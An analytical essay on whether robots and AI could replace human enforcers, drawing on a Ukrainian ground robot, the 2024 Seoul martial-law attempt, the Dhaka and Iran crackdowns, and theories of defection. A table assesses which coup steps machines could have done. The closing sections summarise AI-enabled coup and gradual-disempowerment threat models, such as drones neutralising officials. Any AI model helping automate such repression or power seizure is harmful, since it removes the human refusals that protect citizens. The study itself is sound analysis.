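The operator sat in a shelter some ten kilometres away. Flying drones continuously monitored the area for movement, and the operator fired once somebody had confirmed a threat. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) quotes a corps spokesperson who called this Ukraine's "first fully robotic defensive operation of a position". No soldier stayed at the junction, but the defence needed at least a robot operator, drone pilots and people to confirm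 targets, all working in shifts, though nobody has published how many people were involved.

A service crew about four kilometres from the front looked after the robot every two days, according to Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider interview with NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych. Servicing took four hours at first and two after the unit bought more batteries. Over 45 days that makes about 22 services. If the robot had to leave its position each time, it was away for between

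2/48 ≈ 4% and 4/48 ≈ 8%

of the time, and other weapons or luck had to cover the gap. Charter 97 also says that the robot repeatedly moved between positions on request, so it didn't sit at one spot for 45 days.

The dates are uncertain. Washington Technology puts the operation in the summer of 2025, while Kyiv Post cites a report placing it in late October and early November, a period shorter than 45 days. A commander in the brigade's robot unit confirmed the operation to Kyiv Post's reporter, but he too was on the Ukrainian side. No Russian account or independent observer seems to have confirmed the full 45 days.

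The robot probably benefited from surprise. The Russians didn't suspect that the position had no soldiers, according to Nasha Niva's *Secret weapon. Ukrainian robot machine gunner held off Russia for six weeks*, which is based on a Telegraph report. Attackers who knew they faced one machine could wait for its batteries to run down or get it to waste its ammunition. An M2 firing continuously would use 500 rounds in about a minute. The corps says there is never enough battery charge or ammunition.

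Holding out for 45 days isn't exceptional by human standards. Infantry on this front sometimes stay in a position for months because drones make it so dangerous to relieve them. The robot's main advantage was that no soldier had to occupy the position.

### Can drones hold territory?

Military analysts have long argued that drones can't hold territory. Zenko and Kreps (2014), in *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation*, wrote about large aircraft such as the American Predator and Reaper, which can watch a target for up to 14 hours without refuelling. *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016) cites them for the view that drones can't take and hold foreign territory because their range, speed and lethality are too limited, and adds that no form of airpower can do so on its own. Azerbaijan used drones to destroy many Armenian tanks and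 guns in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, but Joël Postma thought they remained secondary to infantry because they couldn't hold ground.

Engineers have since loosened some of the limits on range, speed and lethality that drones had at the time. The argument about airpower is stronger, because an aircraft has to leave or land and can't block a road, but it doesn't apply to a tracked vehicle with a machine gun. If the account of the 45 days is even roughly right, a machine can stay on a piece of ground and keep enemy infantry off it for weeks, with people coming near only to service the machine.

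Infantry would call this holding ground, but it is denial rather than custody, because the operator could only shoot or not shoot anyone who approached. He couldn't ask a man for his papers, search his bag or send him to another road. He seldom needed to at a junction where almost everyone approaching was an enemy soldier, but he would in an inhabited town, where almost everyone would be a civilian.

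The Ukrainians recognise this difference. Olena Kryzhanivska, the defence analyst who first reported the 45-day operation, told Washington Technology that children and elderly people still live in areas where Ukrainian forces operate, so letting robots decide for themselves to kill there would be very dangerous. Ukrainian officials also said that soldiers would stay involved in such decisions. Because a person must take part in each decision to kill, even denying ground requires trained operators. The officials added that ground robots are significantly harder to operate than flying drones because they meet many more obstacles.

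Ukrainian officers disagree about how far robots can replace infantry. Biletskyi has argued that units actively using robots could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026 and perhaps 80% fewer later, according to Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. Lev Pashko, chief of staff of the Azov brigade, told a symposium in Washington that robots take on the most dangerous work but infantry ultimately decides everything, according to razomua.media's *"A robot doesn't bleed" — but the infantry still holds the position*. Pashko has the better case for now, but Biletskyi was talking about the future, and robot use is growing quickly. Ukraine counted 22,000 ground-robot missions in the three months before Zelenskyy's speech. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*, gives 31,398 for October 2026 alone,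 more than four times the earlier monthly average.

Few of these missions involve fighting. Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to the Ukrainian forces, says that only "a very small number" have combat roles (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). The rest mostly carry supplies, and people still have to load and repair them. DW describes soldiers near Kupiansk hurriedly loading robots at midnight while Russian drones circle five kilometres away. In Frontliner's *Robotic warfare*, mechanics and programmers work around the clock to keep the Khartiia brigade's supply robots running. Robots have moved some soldiers from trenches to workshops, which saves lives but saves less labour than the drop in soldiers at the front suggests.

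### How many people an occupation takes

A common rule of thumb is that occupying a hostile population takes 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. It comes largely from *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), in which James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared the size of past security forces with the populations they controlled. British-led forces had about 20 per 1,000 during the Malayan insurgency and in Northern Ireland, while American police and the constabulary that the US Army set up in occupied Germany after the Second World War each had a little over two. According to the US military's 2006 counterinsurgency manual, many consider 20 the minimum, but any fixed ratio depends on the situation.

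For a city of one million people, the rule gives

1,000,000 × 20/1,000 = 20,000 personnel.

They can't all be on duty at once. If each round-the-clock post takes about five people, as in a prison, roughly 4,000 of them would be working at any moment, or one for every 250 residents.

Critics doubt that 20 is a meaningful threshold. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the idea in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) with data on 171 campaigns since the First World War. Denser forces tended to do somewhat better, but he found no point at which success became likely. A single ratio also does not account for how well trained the forces are, whether they speak the language or how many residents are willing to fight. At the German ratio, the same city would need only about 2,200 people. In 2017, the authorities in Xinjiang controlled the population very tightly with only about a quarter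 of the rule's ratio, not counting paramilitary police. The rule therefore gives a rough estimate of the labour needed where many people resist with weapons, but is a poor guide elsewhere.

The table lists some of the work those 20,000 people would do and the closest thing that Ukrainian robots have done.

| Job in an occupied city | What Ukrainian drones and ground robots have done |
|---|---|
| Carrying supplies | Most deliveries on parts of the front |
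| Evacuating the wounded | Done under fire |
| Watching streets | Flying drones watch the front continuously |
| Stopping armed attackers at a junction | One robot, for 45 days |
| Escorting prisoners | Led men who cooperated; carried one whom soldiers had captured |
| Checking people and vehicles at a checkpoint | No known case |
| Searching homes | No known case |
| Arresting people who resist | No known case |
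| Guarding and feeding detainees | No known case |
| Hearing complaints and settling disputes | No known case |

The robots have mostly done jobs that both an occupying force and a front-line army need. Automating those jobs could still free many people, because drivers, sentries and lookouts make up a good part of any force. If Biletskyi's percentages applied to the whole city force, a 30% cut would leave 14,000 people and an 80% cut would leave 4,000. But he was talking about infantry in trenches, who spend much of their time watching for attackers and trying to survive. Gartzke's forecast of cheap automated occupation similarly extrapolates from patrolling to governing. The lower half of the table has no known cases partly because Ukraine is defending its own towns and has had little reason to build robots that search houses.

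An occupier's robots would also have to survive among people who wanted them gone. When a Ukrainian robot got stuck in mud near the Russian border in November 2026, two locals on bicycles stopped and pulled it out with a rope. In a hostile city, passers-by could have left it there, stripped it for parts or set it on fire, and the occupier would have had to send soldiers to recover it.

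## Orders refused and orders obeyed: Seoul, Dhaka and Iran

Ukraine can usually count on the people who operate its robots, because they are defending their own country. A government is less sure that its soldiers and police will obey when it sends them against its own citizens. In Seoul in December 2024, officers stalled long enough for parliament to vote to end martial law. In Dhaka four months earlier, the army let protesters march into the capital, and the prime minister fled. In Iran in January 2026, security forces killed thousands of protesters, and the government survived.

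### The order to empty parliament in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, after months of conflict with an opposition-controlled parliament. Under South Korea's constitution, a president has to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members demand it. Yoon therefore had to keep 151 lawmakers from meeting and voting. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances, and more than 200 soldiers went in around midnight, according to ICONnect, a blog on constitutional law. Some lawmakers climbed over the walls.

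The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had told military counterintelligence officers to arrest 14 leading politicians. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) reports that the 14 included the speaker of the Assembly and Lee Jae Myung, then opposition leader and now president.

The orders called for more force as lawmakers filled the chamber. In its ruling of 4 April 2025, published in English in *SPECIAL NOTE*, the Constitutional Court found that Yoon had told the head of the army's special forces to break down the doors and drag everyone out. An officer testified that Yoon wanted four men to drag out each lawmaker and was willing to have soldiers shoot the door open, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*. Between 12:50 and 1:00 in the morning, the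 special forces chief passed the order to a brigade commander and added that he could cut the electricity, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. At 1:02 the 190 lawmakers who had got in voted unanimously to end martial law.

Four soldiers per lawmaker is a lot of labour. To get from 190 members to below 151, the army would have had to remove 40. Doing that in one go would have taken

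40 × 4 = 160 soldiers,

which is most of the force that had entered, and staff had barricaded the way to the chamber with furniture.

Yoon says he only wanted to alert the public to the opposition's obstruction and would have respected a vote. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that the general who led the capital's garrison testified that he heard Yoon say "drag them out". The general said "them" did not mean lawmakers, because Yoon would have said "arrest" for lawmakers. The courts have rejected both accounts so far. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. His appeal was still pending in late November, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

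### Who stalled, and how

Military helicopters needed permission to fly over central Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang turned down their first request 19 minutes after the declaration because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) reports that Kim refused three times in all, which delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. They arrived at 23:40, 82 minutes before the vote. Without the delay, the troops would have had about two hours before the vote, and fewer lawmakers would have been inside when the helicopters landed.

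Won describes several other refusals. Seven lawyers at the counterintelligence command objected to seizing the election commission's servers without a proper legal basis. A lawyer at the army's 1st Corps advised that an order to set up a joint operations room with the police was illegal, and the corps sent no troops, although other units did. Yoon phoned the deputy head of the National Intelligence Service to ask for help with the arrests, but the deputy did not help.

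At the Assembly, the defence minister kept pressing the special forces chief to act. The Korea Times (2024) reports that the chief told his field commanders he was at his wit's end, and that he halted the entry after they said they could not proceed. The Asia Business Daily reports that one of his battalion commanders later testified that his men could have suppressed citizens but had no intention of doing so.

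Few of these people refused everything. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, ordered the blockade of the Assembly but decided not to arrest lawmakers because, he testified, he felt that "this is not right" (Financial News, 2025). A court sentenced him to 12 years in prison. General Park An-su issued the decree banning political activity and asked the police to close the gates, but he also forbade the special forces to use Tasers or blank rounds. The court counted this restriction in his favour and sentenced him to ten years (최, 2026).

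Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's case is still disputed. His superior ordered him to bring out the lawmakers, and he told approaching troops to wait on the far side of Seogang Bridge. Many South Koreans regard him as a hero. One special prosecutor decided not to charge him, but a second indicted him in August 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that prosecutors argue he had already sent other troops towards the Assembly and did not withdraw them promptly. Investigators also have evidence that he told the units at the bridge to leave their guns in the vehicles and take batons, according to Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*. That instruction can be read as restraint or as preparation for dragging people out.

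The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. The court that tried the commanders gave much the same explanation for the lack of direct force. Neither court tried to say which group mattered more. Their effects are hard to separate because a soldier who wants to go slowly can do so more easily when a crowd is in the way.

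Five senior commanders who obeyed were sentenced to between nine and 18 years in prison in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). A month earlier, the commander of the special forces unit that flew into the Assembly had received 12 years. Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026) reports that the same court acquitted two officers, one of them accused of helping with the arrests, because it could not establish that they shared the plan's purpose. Officers in a future crisis will know about these sentences, but they will also know that courts punish failed coups far more often than successful ones.

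### What machines could have done in Seoul

The table breaks the operation into steps. The last column is a judgment based on what machines have done elsewhere.

| Step | What happened | What machines could do |
|---|---|---|
| Locate 14 politicians | The police chief and the deputy spy chief did not help | Most of it, using phones and cameras |
| Get troops to the Assembly | An airspace controller delayed them | Fly them there |
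| Keep lawmakers out | Police closed the gates; some lawmakers climbed in | Watch the walls and threaten climbers |
| Cut the power | The order came minutes before the vote | All of it |
| Break into the building | Soldiers smashed windows | Much of it |
| Remove lawmakers | Nobody did it | Nothing yet demonstrated |
| Detain them | The plan never got that far | Watch the cells |

Automation could have removed some of the people who stalled. Software that approved every military flight would have avoided the delay caused by Colonel Kim's question, and a phone-tracking system would not have needed the deputy spy chief. The troops might then have reached the chamber before a majority of lawmakers did, locked it, and had fewer people to drag out. So machines could have helped the plan a good deal without touching anyone. But lawmakers were determined to get in, and soldiers would still have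 had to take hold of those who did.

Drones like those in Tirana could have driven the lawmakers out by dropping tear gas through the broken windows, but the lawmakers would have been free to regroup and try again.

Killing the lawmakers would have stopped the vote, but it would not have given Yoon most of what he wanted. He claimed to be acting under the constitution, and a massacre would have ended any pretence that this was a lawful emergency. He also needed ministers, judges, police and ordinary officials to keep working for him the next morning. Eighteen of the 190 lawmakers in the chamber came from his own party, whose leader was also on the arrest list. According to 최, the plan included seizing and questioning election officials, from whom Yoon hoped to get evidence of fraud, and they had to be alive to provide it.

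A ruler who cared less about appearances might have chosen differently. South Korea's army left more than 200 people dead or missing when it crushed protests in Gwangju in 1980, and Chun Doo-hwan, the general behind it, stayed in power until 1988. But Chun also relied on troops to occupy the Assembly and arrest leading opposition politicians.

Yoon's arrest also depended on enforcers. When investigators came for him on 3 January 2025, about 200 presidential guards and soldiers formed a human wall, and the investigators gave up after more than five hours. They returned on 15 January with some 3,000 police officers, ladders and wire cutters. Most of the guards stayed out of the way, and the investigators took him into custody. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against him for obstructing them.

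### Dhaka: the army stands aside

In June 2024 a court in Bangladesh restored a rule that reserved 30% of government jobs for descendants of fighters in the 1971 war of independence. Students protested, and the movement grew into a revolt against Sheikh Hasina, who had been prime minister for 15 years. *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025), an investigation by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), drew on more than 230 interviews with victims and witnesses and 36 with officials.

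Hasina's government brought in one force after another. Supporters of her party's student wing attacked students with sticks, blades and some guns. Then came police, border guards and the Rapid Action Battalion, a special police unit. On the evening of 18 July the government reinforced the orders allowing these forces to use lethal force, and from the next day they fired indiscriminately into crowds. On 20 July the government imposed a curfew and sent in the army. OHCHR estimates that as many as 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them killed by military rifles and shotguns. UN Geneva's *Bangladesh protests probe reveals top leaders led brutal repression* (2025) adds that 44 police officers also died, according to the police.

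Machines had a supporting role. On 17 November 2025, Bangladesh's International Crimes Tribunal convicted Hasina of crimes against humanity and sentenced her to death in her absence. It found that she had ordered the use of drones to locate protesters, and of helicopters and lethal weapons against them. Hasina, who is in India, called the verdict biased and politically motivated, and human rights groups criticised the use of the death penalty against an absent defendant. OHCHR's summary is more cautious about the helicopters. It says police used them to try to intimidate protesters, and a chapter heading calls the helicopters' use of force "possibly unlawful".

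The government also used custody heavily. In late July, soldiers joined police in raids meant to keep the protests from starting again, and the authorities arrested more than 11,700 people in all. Intelligence officers abducted several student leaders and pressed them to call off the movement. Six of them did so in a video from the detectives' headquarters, but other organisers dismissed the statement as coerced and carried on. The protests returned at the beginning of August, larger than before.

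By then the army was wavering. Witnesses told OHCHR that junior officers increasingly resisted orders to fire on civilians, and that they told the army chief at a large meeting on 3 August that they did not want to shoot. Reuters reported that on the night of 4 August the army chief decided with his generals that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a new curfew. Protesters had called a march on Dhaka for the next day. The army and the border guards had helped plan how to stop it, but on the day they mostly let people through. The police shot and killed many marchers but could not stop the march. Hasina flew to India that afternoon.

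The shooting on 5 August shows that Hasina's government could still kill people after the army had stood aside, but it could no longer block the roads into a city of more than ten million. Earlier, too, the army had helped largely by being present. OHCHR found that on 20 and 21 July soldiers gave the police physical cover on the highway between Dhaka and Chittagong, so that officers could shoot without fear of counterattack. In the days after Hasina left, police abandoned stations across the country and students directed traffic.

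Armed drones might have let the government shoot more marchers without the army. Enough shooting might have turned the marchers back, since something similar happened in Iran.

### Iran: killing on a larger scale

Protests over the economy began in Tehran's bazaar on 28 December 2025 and turned against the government. They reached all 31 provinces and about 190 cities, according to Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway. The authorities cut off the internet on 8 January, as huge crowds came out. Security forces shot at protesters in many places over the next few days. The group's *New Evidence of Systematic Killings and Violent Suppression* reports that they chased young people through side streets and opened fire in the northern city of Rasht, and shot from rooftops in Mashhad.

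The death toll is disputed. A government foundation for war dead put it at 3,117, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran releases official death toll of 3,117* (2026). The foundation described 2,427 of the dead as civilians and security personnel, and presumably regarded the other 690 as attackers. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) gives a slightly higher count and says the real number is well above it. HRANA, a news agency in the United States that verifies deaths case by case, has the highest running count. It reached 5,848 on 26 January, according to Business Recorder's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll nears 6,000* (2026). *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* gives later figures, evidently from the same agency, and the Wikipedia article *2026 Iran massacres* collects others.

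| Who made the count | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, 21 January | 3,117 | Protesters, bystanders and security forces |
| Iran Human Rights, mid-January | At least 3,428 | Protesters, in 15 provinces |
| Health ministry sources quoted by Iran Human Rights | About 3,500 | Both sides, 8–12 January only |
| HRANA, 28 January | 6,221 | Confirmed deaths, 5,858 of them protesters |
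| HRANA, February | 7,007 | Confirmed deaths, 6,488 of them protesters |
| Various estimates by mid-January | 12,000–20,000 | Mostly protesters |
| Medical and morgue staff quoted by the Guardian | Possibly over 30,000 | All deaths |

The lower figures cover deaths that somebody documented or the government admitted, and the higher ones are meant to include those that nobody could document during the blackout. On 28 January HRANA was still investigating another 17,091 possible deaths. Confirming them all would have brought its total to 23,312, so a toll above 20,000 is possible but unconfirmed. Even the health ministry sources' figure averages about 700 deaths a day over five days, compared with about 30 a day over six and a half weeks for OHCHR's upper estimate in Bangladesh.

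Counts of arrests vary too. Iran Human Rights had recorded more than 10,000 by mid-January, while HRANA counted 41,283 by 26 January and 42,324 two days later. HRANA also recorded 11,026 people summoned by the security services and 261 broadcasts of forced confessions.

### How much the arrests mattered in Iran

The mass protests had largely ended by mid-January. Judging by the two groups' figures, most of the arrests probably came after that, though the groups count differently and records lag behind events. Ahram Online's *A US-based rights group claims confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000* (2026) reported on 27 January that a wave of arrests was still under way. The killings, the blackout and the heavily armed patrols that followed therefore did more than the arrests to clear the streets.

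The arrests, which went on for months, probably did more to keep people from coming back. In June the intelligence ministry announced 17 arrests in the western province of Ilam alone over the January protests, according to HRANA's *January 2026 Protests*. A second HRANA report with the same title reports that a Tehran court tried Vahid Khan Sanami in May and sentenced him to death for "enmity against God". In the western city of Hamedan, the authorities held Hossein Bahadori for 23 days and then released him on bail of a billion tomans, which gave him a reason to stay at home even while he was free. He received a prison sentence in February, and an appeals court upheld it in late May, HRANA's *January Protests* reports.

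Iran needed officers to make the arrests, interrogators to extract the confessions, judges to hear the cases and guards to hold the prisoners. If it had held 42,324 prisoners at once, with as many guards per prisoner as the Konasheher camps in Xinjiang, it would have needed between 3,000 and 3,900 guards. Iran released many of the prisoners within weeks, which reduced the number of guards it needed, and it already had a large prison system.

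Iran's government killed thousands of people in a few days, but it still made about seven arrests for every death that HRANA had confirmed by 28 January. If the true toll was 20,000, the ratio falls to about two. Bangladesh made about eight arrests for every death in OHCHR's upper estimate. Nobody can say whether Iran's government would have fallen without the arrests, because it never stopped making them. In Bangladesh, new protests began within two weeks despite the mass arrests, so detaining people does not guarantee that a government will survive.

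There were no reports of whole units changing sides in Iran, though individuals may well have refused orders without anyone outside learning of it.

### An arrest order that the Stasi ignored

On 8 October 1989, East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, and the head of its secret police, Erich Mielke, ordered the Stasi to carry out a state-of-emergency plan that involved detaining a large number of people indefinitely. The Stasi's local offices, which were supposed to make the arrests, ignored the order, according to *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024).

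The Stasi's files already listed some 86,000 people for arrest, internment or closer surveillance in a crisis. Finding the people was therefore not the difficulty, though a computer could have produced the list faster.

The evidence for the refusal is thin. Dragu and Gieczewski mention it in a footnote based on a single book by the journalist John Koehler. They do not say whether the offices openly refused, waited for others to move first, or thought the plan hopeless. The East German police were still willing to arrest people that weekend, and took in more than a thousand in East Berlin. But the mass internment never happened. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while thousands of police and soldiers stood by, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

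### Does defection decide uprisings?

The best-known evidence on defection comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or secede between 1900 and 2006. Campaigns that were mostly nonviolent succeeded 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected.

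The figure of 46 makes sense as a ratio of odds. It can't be a ratio of success rates, because roughly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without defections. For example, a campaign with a 30% chance of success has odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 46 gives odds of about 20, or a 95% chance. On this reading, defection nearly guarantees success, though many campaigns succeed without it.

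Critics have raised two main problems. Fabrice Lehoucq, in *Does Nonviolence Work?* (2016), questioned how well such data cover failed campaigns. If a government crushes a movement before it grows, historians may never record it as a campaign. The second problem is that defection may be a result of the ruler's coming defeat rather than its cause, because soldiers have good reason to abandon a ruler who is about to lose anyway. Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010.

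The timing of the refusals helps show whether they affected the outcomes. In Seoul, Colonel Kim first turned the helicopters away 19 minutes after the declaration, when nobody could have known who would win, so he cannot have been joining the winning side. The delay he caused probably affected the result. Dhaka is more ambiguous. The officers met after five weeks of protest, when Hasina was already losing control, and some of them may have wanted good relations with whoever replaced her. Still, on the morning of 5 August the government had a plan to stop the march and enough troops to attempt it, and it fell within hours after those troops failed to act. Iran had vast protests but no large defections, and its government survived.

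The cases fit Chenoweth and Stephan's finding, but they are a weak test of it, because these crises are famous partly for what the soldiers did. They do suggest that quiet defection can be enough. Hardly any soldiers in Seoul or Dhaka joined the opposition, but some waited at a bridge, asked for clarification or stood by the road.

### When indiscriminate violence backfires

Indiscriminate violence targets people for where they are or which group they belong to, while selective violence targets them for what they did. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued that indiscriminate violence tends to backfire. If an army burns a village regardless of what its residents do, obeying the army doesn't protect them, and they may be safer with the rebels. Selective violence gives people a reason to obey, but it requires information about individuals,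 which usually comes from their neighbours.

Research on bombing in Vietnam supports him. Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Kalyvas found in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011) that bombing shifted control of South Vietnamese villages towards the communist rebels. Evidence from Chechnya conflicts with this. Jason Lyall, in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), compared villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not. Much of the shelling was close to random, and some gunners were drunk. Rebel attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24% relative to the others. Lyall measured attacks over a short period after the shelling, so his result shows that shelling can suppress violence for a while but is weaker evidence about loyalty.

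In Bangladesh, indiscriminate fire does seem to have backfired. OHCHR concluded that it suppressed neither the protests nor the growing violence. Around one in eight of the dead were children, as many as 180 according to BenarNews' *UN Bangladesh report*. Each funeral gave more people a reason to march, and the killings also helped to turn junior army officers against their orders. Kalyvas's explanation is about civilians choosing sides and doesn't cover this effect on the officers. When a government depends on human enforcers, violence can also backfire by making them unwilling to continue.

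The Iranian killings fit less well with the idea that indiscriminate violence fails. But Iran's forces were indiscriminate mainly about whom they shot in a crowd, and most people could avoid the danger by staying at home. Obedience therefore made people much safer, which is roughly the condition under which Kalyvas expects violence to work. Iranians also had no rebel army to turn to. The safety of staying at home can't be the whole explanation, since Bangladeshis could stay at home too. The killing in Iran was much faster, it happened behind an internet blackout, and the forces kept obeying orders. With only two cases, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

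### Why some forces keep obeying

Rulers have long worried that a strong army might overthrow them. Jack Paine's *Crafting the Dictator's Military* adds the danger that the army will let someone else do so. In its formal model, an army facing a popular threat can repress it, stage a coup or accept a new government of outsiders. A professional army can expect to keep its pay and position under many new governments, so it has less reason to fight for the old one. A force built on personal loyalty to the ruler expects to do badly after his fall, so it represses harder.

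Paine finds that a personally loyal force suits the ruler best when the threat stops short of revolution. If revolutionaries would destroy the existing army after winning, professional soldiers also have a strong reason to fight. A ruler may then prefer them because they fight better, even though they are more likely to stage a coup.

Dragu and Gieczewski reach a related result by studying embezzlement. In their model, a ruler gives a security chief a budget B. The chief spends S on protecting the regime and pockets the rest, and the regime survives with probability αS, where α measures how competent the force is. If the regime falls, the chief loses a share γ of what he pocketed. The amount he chooses to spend on protection is

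S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ),

or nothing if this is negative. Suppose that the ruler's wealth is 1, the budget is 0.8 and α is 0.8. A chief who would lose everything with the regime (γ = 1) spends 0.4, which is still only half of the budget. One who would lose 80% of his takings spends about 0.24. One who would lose half spends nothing, because he is better off stealing the whole budget and letting the regime fall. The model is about money, but an officer deciding how hard to try with an unpleasant order faces a similar choice.

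Both models fit the three crises fairly well. South Korean officers had careers that would outlast a president with two and a half years left in office. Bangladesh's army remained intact after Hasina left and helped install the government that replaced hers. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from the regular army, exist to protect the Islamic Republic and own large businesses. They could expect to lose their power, their income and perhaps their lives if the republic fell.

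## Could a regime rule without human enforcers?

Officers in Seoul, Dhaka and Tehran all had reason to think about what would happen to them if their ruler fell. A machine has no career to protect, and for more than fifty years writers have argued that a ruler with enough machines could stop worrying about whether soldiers would obey. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt quoted a forecast that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". She thought that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers (reprinted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics*, 2013). Only robot soldiers could change this, she wrote, because they might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased".

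Arendt imagined a ruler who could kill anyone, but she didn't say that he could also imprison anyone. Later writers have seldom distinguished between these powers, although some of their arguments require only machines that can kill, while others also require machines that can arrest and detain people.

### Arguments that need only machines that kill

The economist and blogger Noah Smith argues from the history of weapons in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (2014). In the version that the news site Quartz published, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, he writes that mounted nobles with lifelong training dominated medieval battlefields until farmers with two weeks' training could shoot them. From then on, rulers had to motivate large numbers of ordinary people, and even Stalin and Mao needed some popular support. Once autonomous armed drones cost less than infantry, a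 few rich "Robot Lords" could ignore what everyone else wanted. In his most extreme scenario, they live in walled enclaves while swarms of robots keep the starving majority off the farms and mines.

The Robot Lords never need to arrest anyone. They only need machines that shoot trespassers, and a Ukrainian robot has already kept soldiers away from a road junction for weeks. The historical argument that cheap weapons helped ordinary people win political rights is less convincing. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that makes a similar argument, objects that guns and pikes had clearly beaten cavalry by about 1500 without bringing democracy. Cheap weapons may still have helped, but they took centuries to do so.

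Smith renewed his forecast in November 2025 in Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society*, republished by Asia Times (2025). The essay argues that the war in Ukraine has vindicated the forecast and that human infantry will become obsolete because soldiers cost so much more than drones. Smith published a follow-up in May 2026, which the economist Brad DeLong called broadly right in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* (2026). But the 2025 essay is about war between states and does not return to the Robot Lords. Drones' success against infantry supports the military half of the 2014 argument, but it is much weaker evidence on whether drones could control civilians.

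Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, argued on the political science blog Duck of Minerva in 2016 that such weapons would appeal to dictators. She started from the theory that leaders survive by rewarding a "winning coalition", the supporters they need to stay in power. Autonomous weapons would reduce a leader's need for human enforcers, who want pay and status and may turn on him if he disappoints them. If he linked the weapons to software that tracks people's movements and online activity, he could frighten even coalition members into supporting him instead of rewarding them.

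Roff's argument works only if machines can find, threaten and kill people. She considers the objection that leaders also depend on large institutions staffed by people, and answers that nobody has yet seen a system of oppression without human enforcers. This is true, but it doesn't explain who would run the ministries. Another objection is that terror rarely works for long. She replies that it might if the regime had enough technology and an income from natural resources or foreign aid.

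### Arguments that also need machines that hold people

In his 2018 talk *Democracy and Robots*, Gartzke predicted that robotic police and AI surveillance and interrogation would help governments control their populations. He also thought that automated occupation might bring a second colonial era, because states can make, buy or take what they want, and robots would make taking it cheaper.

Both predictions depend on custody. Software can already ask questions and compare the answers with phone records, but somebody has to keep the suspect in the room. An occupier who wants more than empty land also has to govern the people on it. Gartzke's later article *Police Drones Are Now Watching You* makes the narrower claim that cheap intelligence about large numbers of people makes autocratic government cheaper. That doesn't require robot police or soldiers. Xinjiang gives the claim some support,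 although the authorities there hired tens of thousands of people to act on the intelligence.

Tokson is more explicit about arrest, writing that a legal right to protest matters little if police robots "attack or arrest anyone who protests", and that one person in control of an automated force could dominate an area without human allies. His main example is from Seoul on the night of martial law, when an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle. He pulled it back and pointed it at her, she asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. Tokson argues that shame would not stop a machine. But the courts found that Yoon wanted the lawmakers dragged out of the chamber, and a machine that was merely willing to shoot would not have done that.

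*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which security forces limit how a government can treat its people. The government can't do too much harm to the groups it recruits from, because the forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual officers and entire organisations can also refuse orders. Automation would weaken both limits. The paper adds that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government. Predicting a protest takes only data, but preventing one means stopping particular people. Governments usually arrest them, or warn them and make arrests if the warning fails. Prevention therefore requires custody, unless the state is prepared to kill people for what its software predicts they will do.

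*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, assumes that a regime could rule without human enforcers. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts and controls robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Robots that capable could presumably make arrests, but the report's scenarios rely on killing and threats. In one, combat robots surround the White House. In another, a company's tiny drones "neutralise" key officials, and thousands of drones then patrol the capital.

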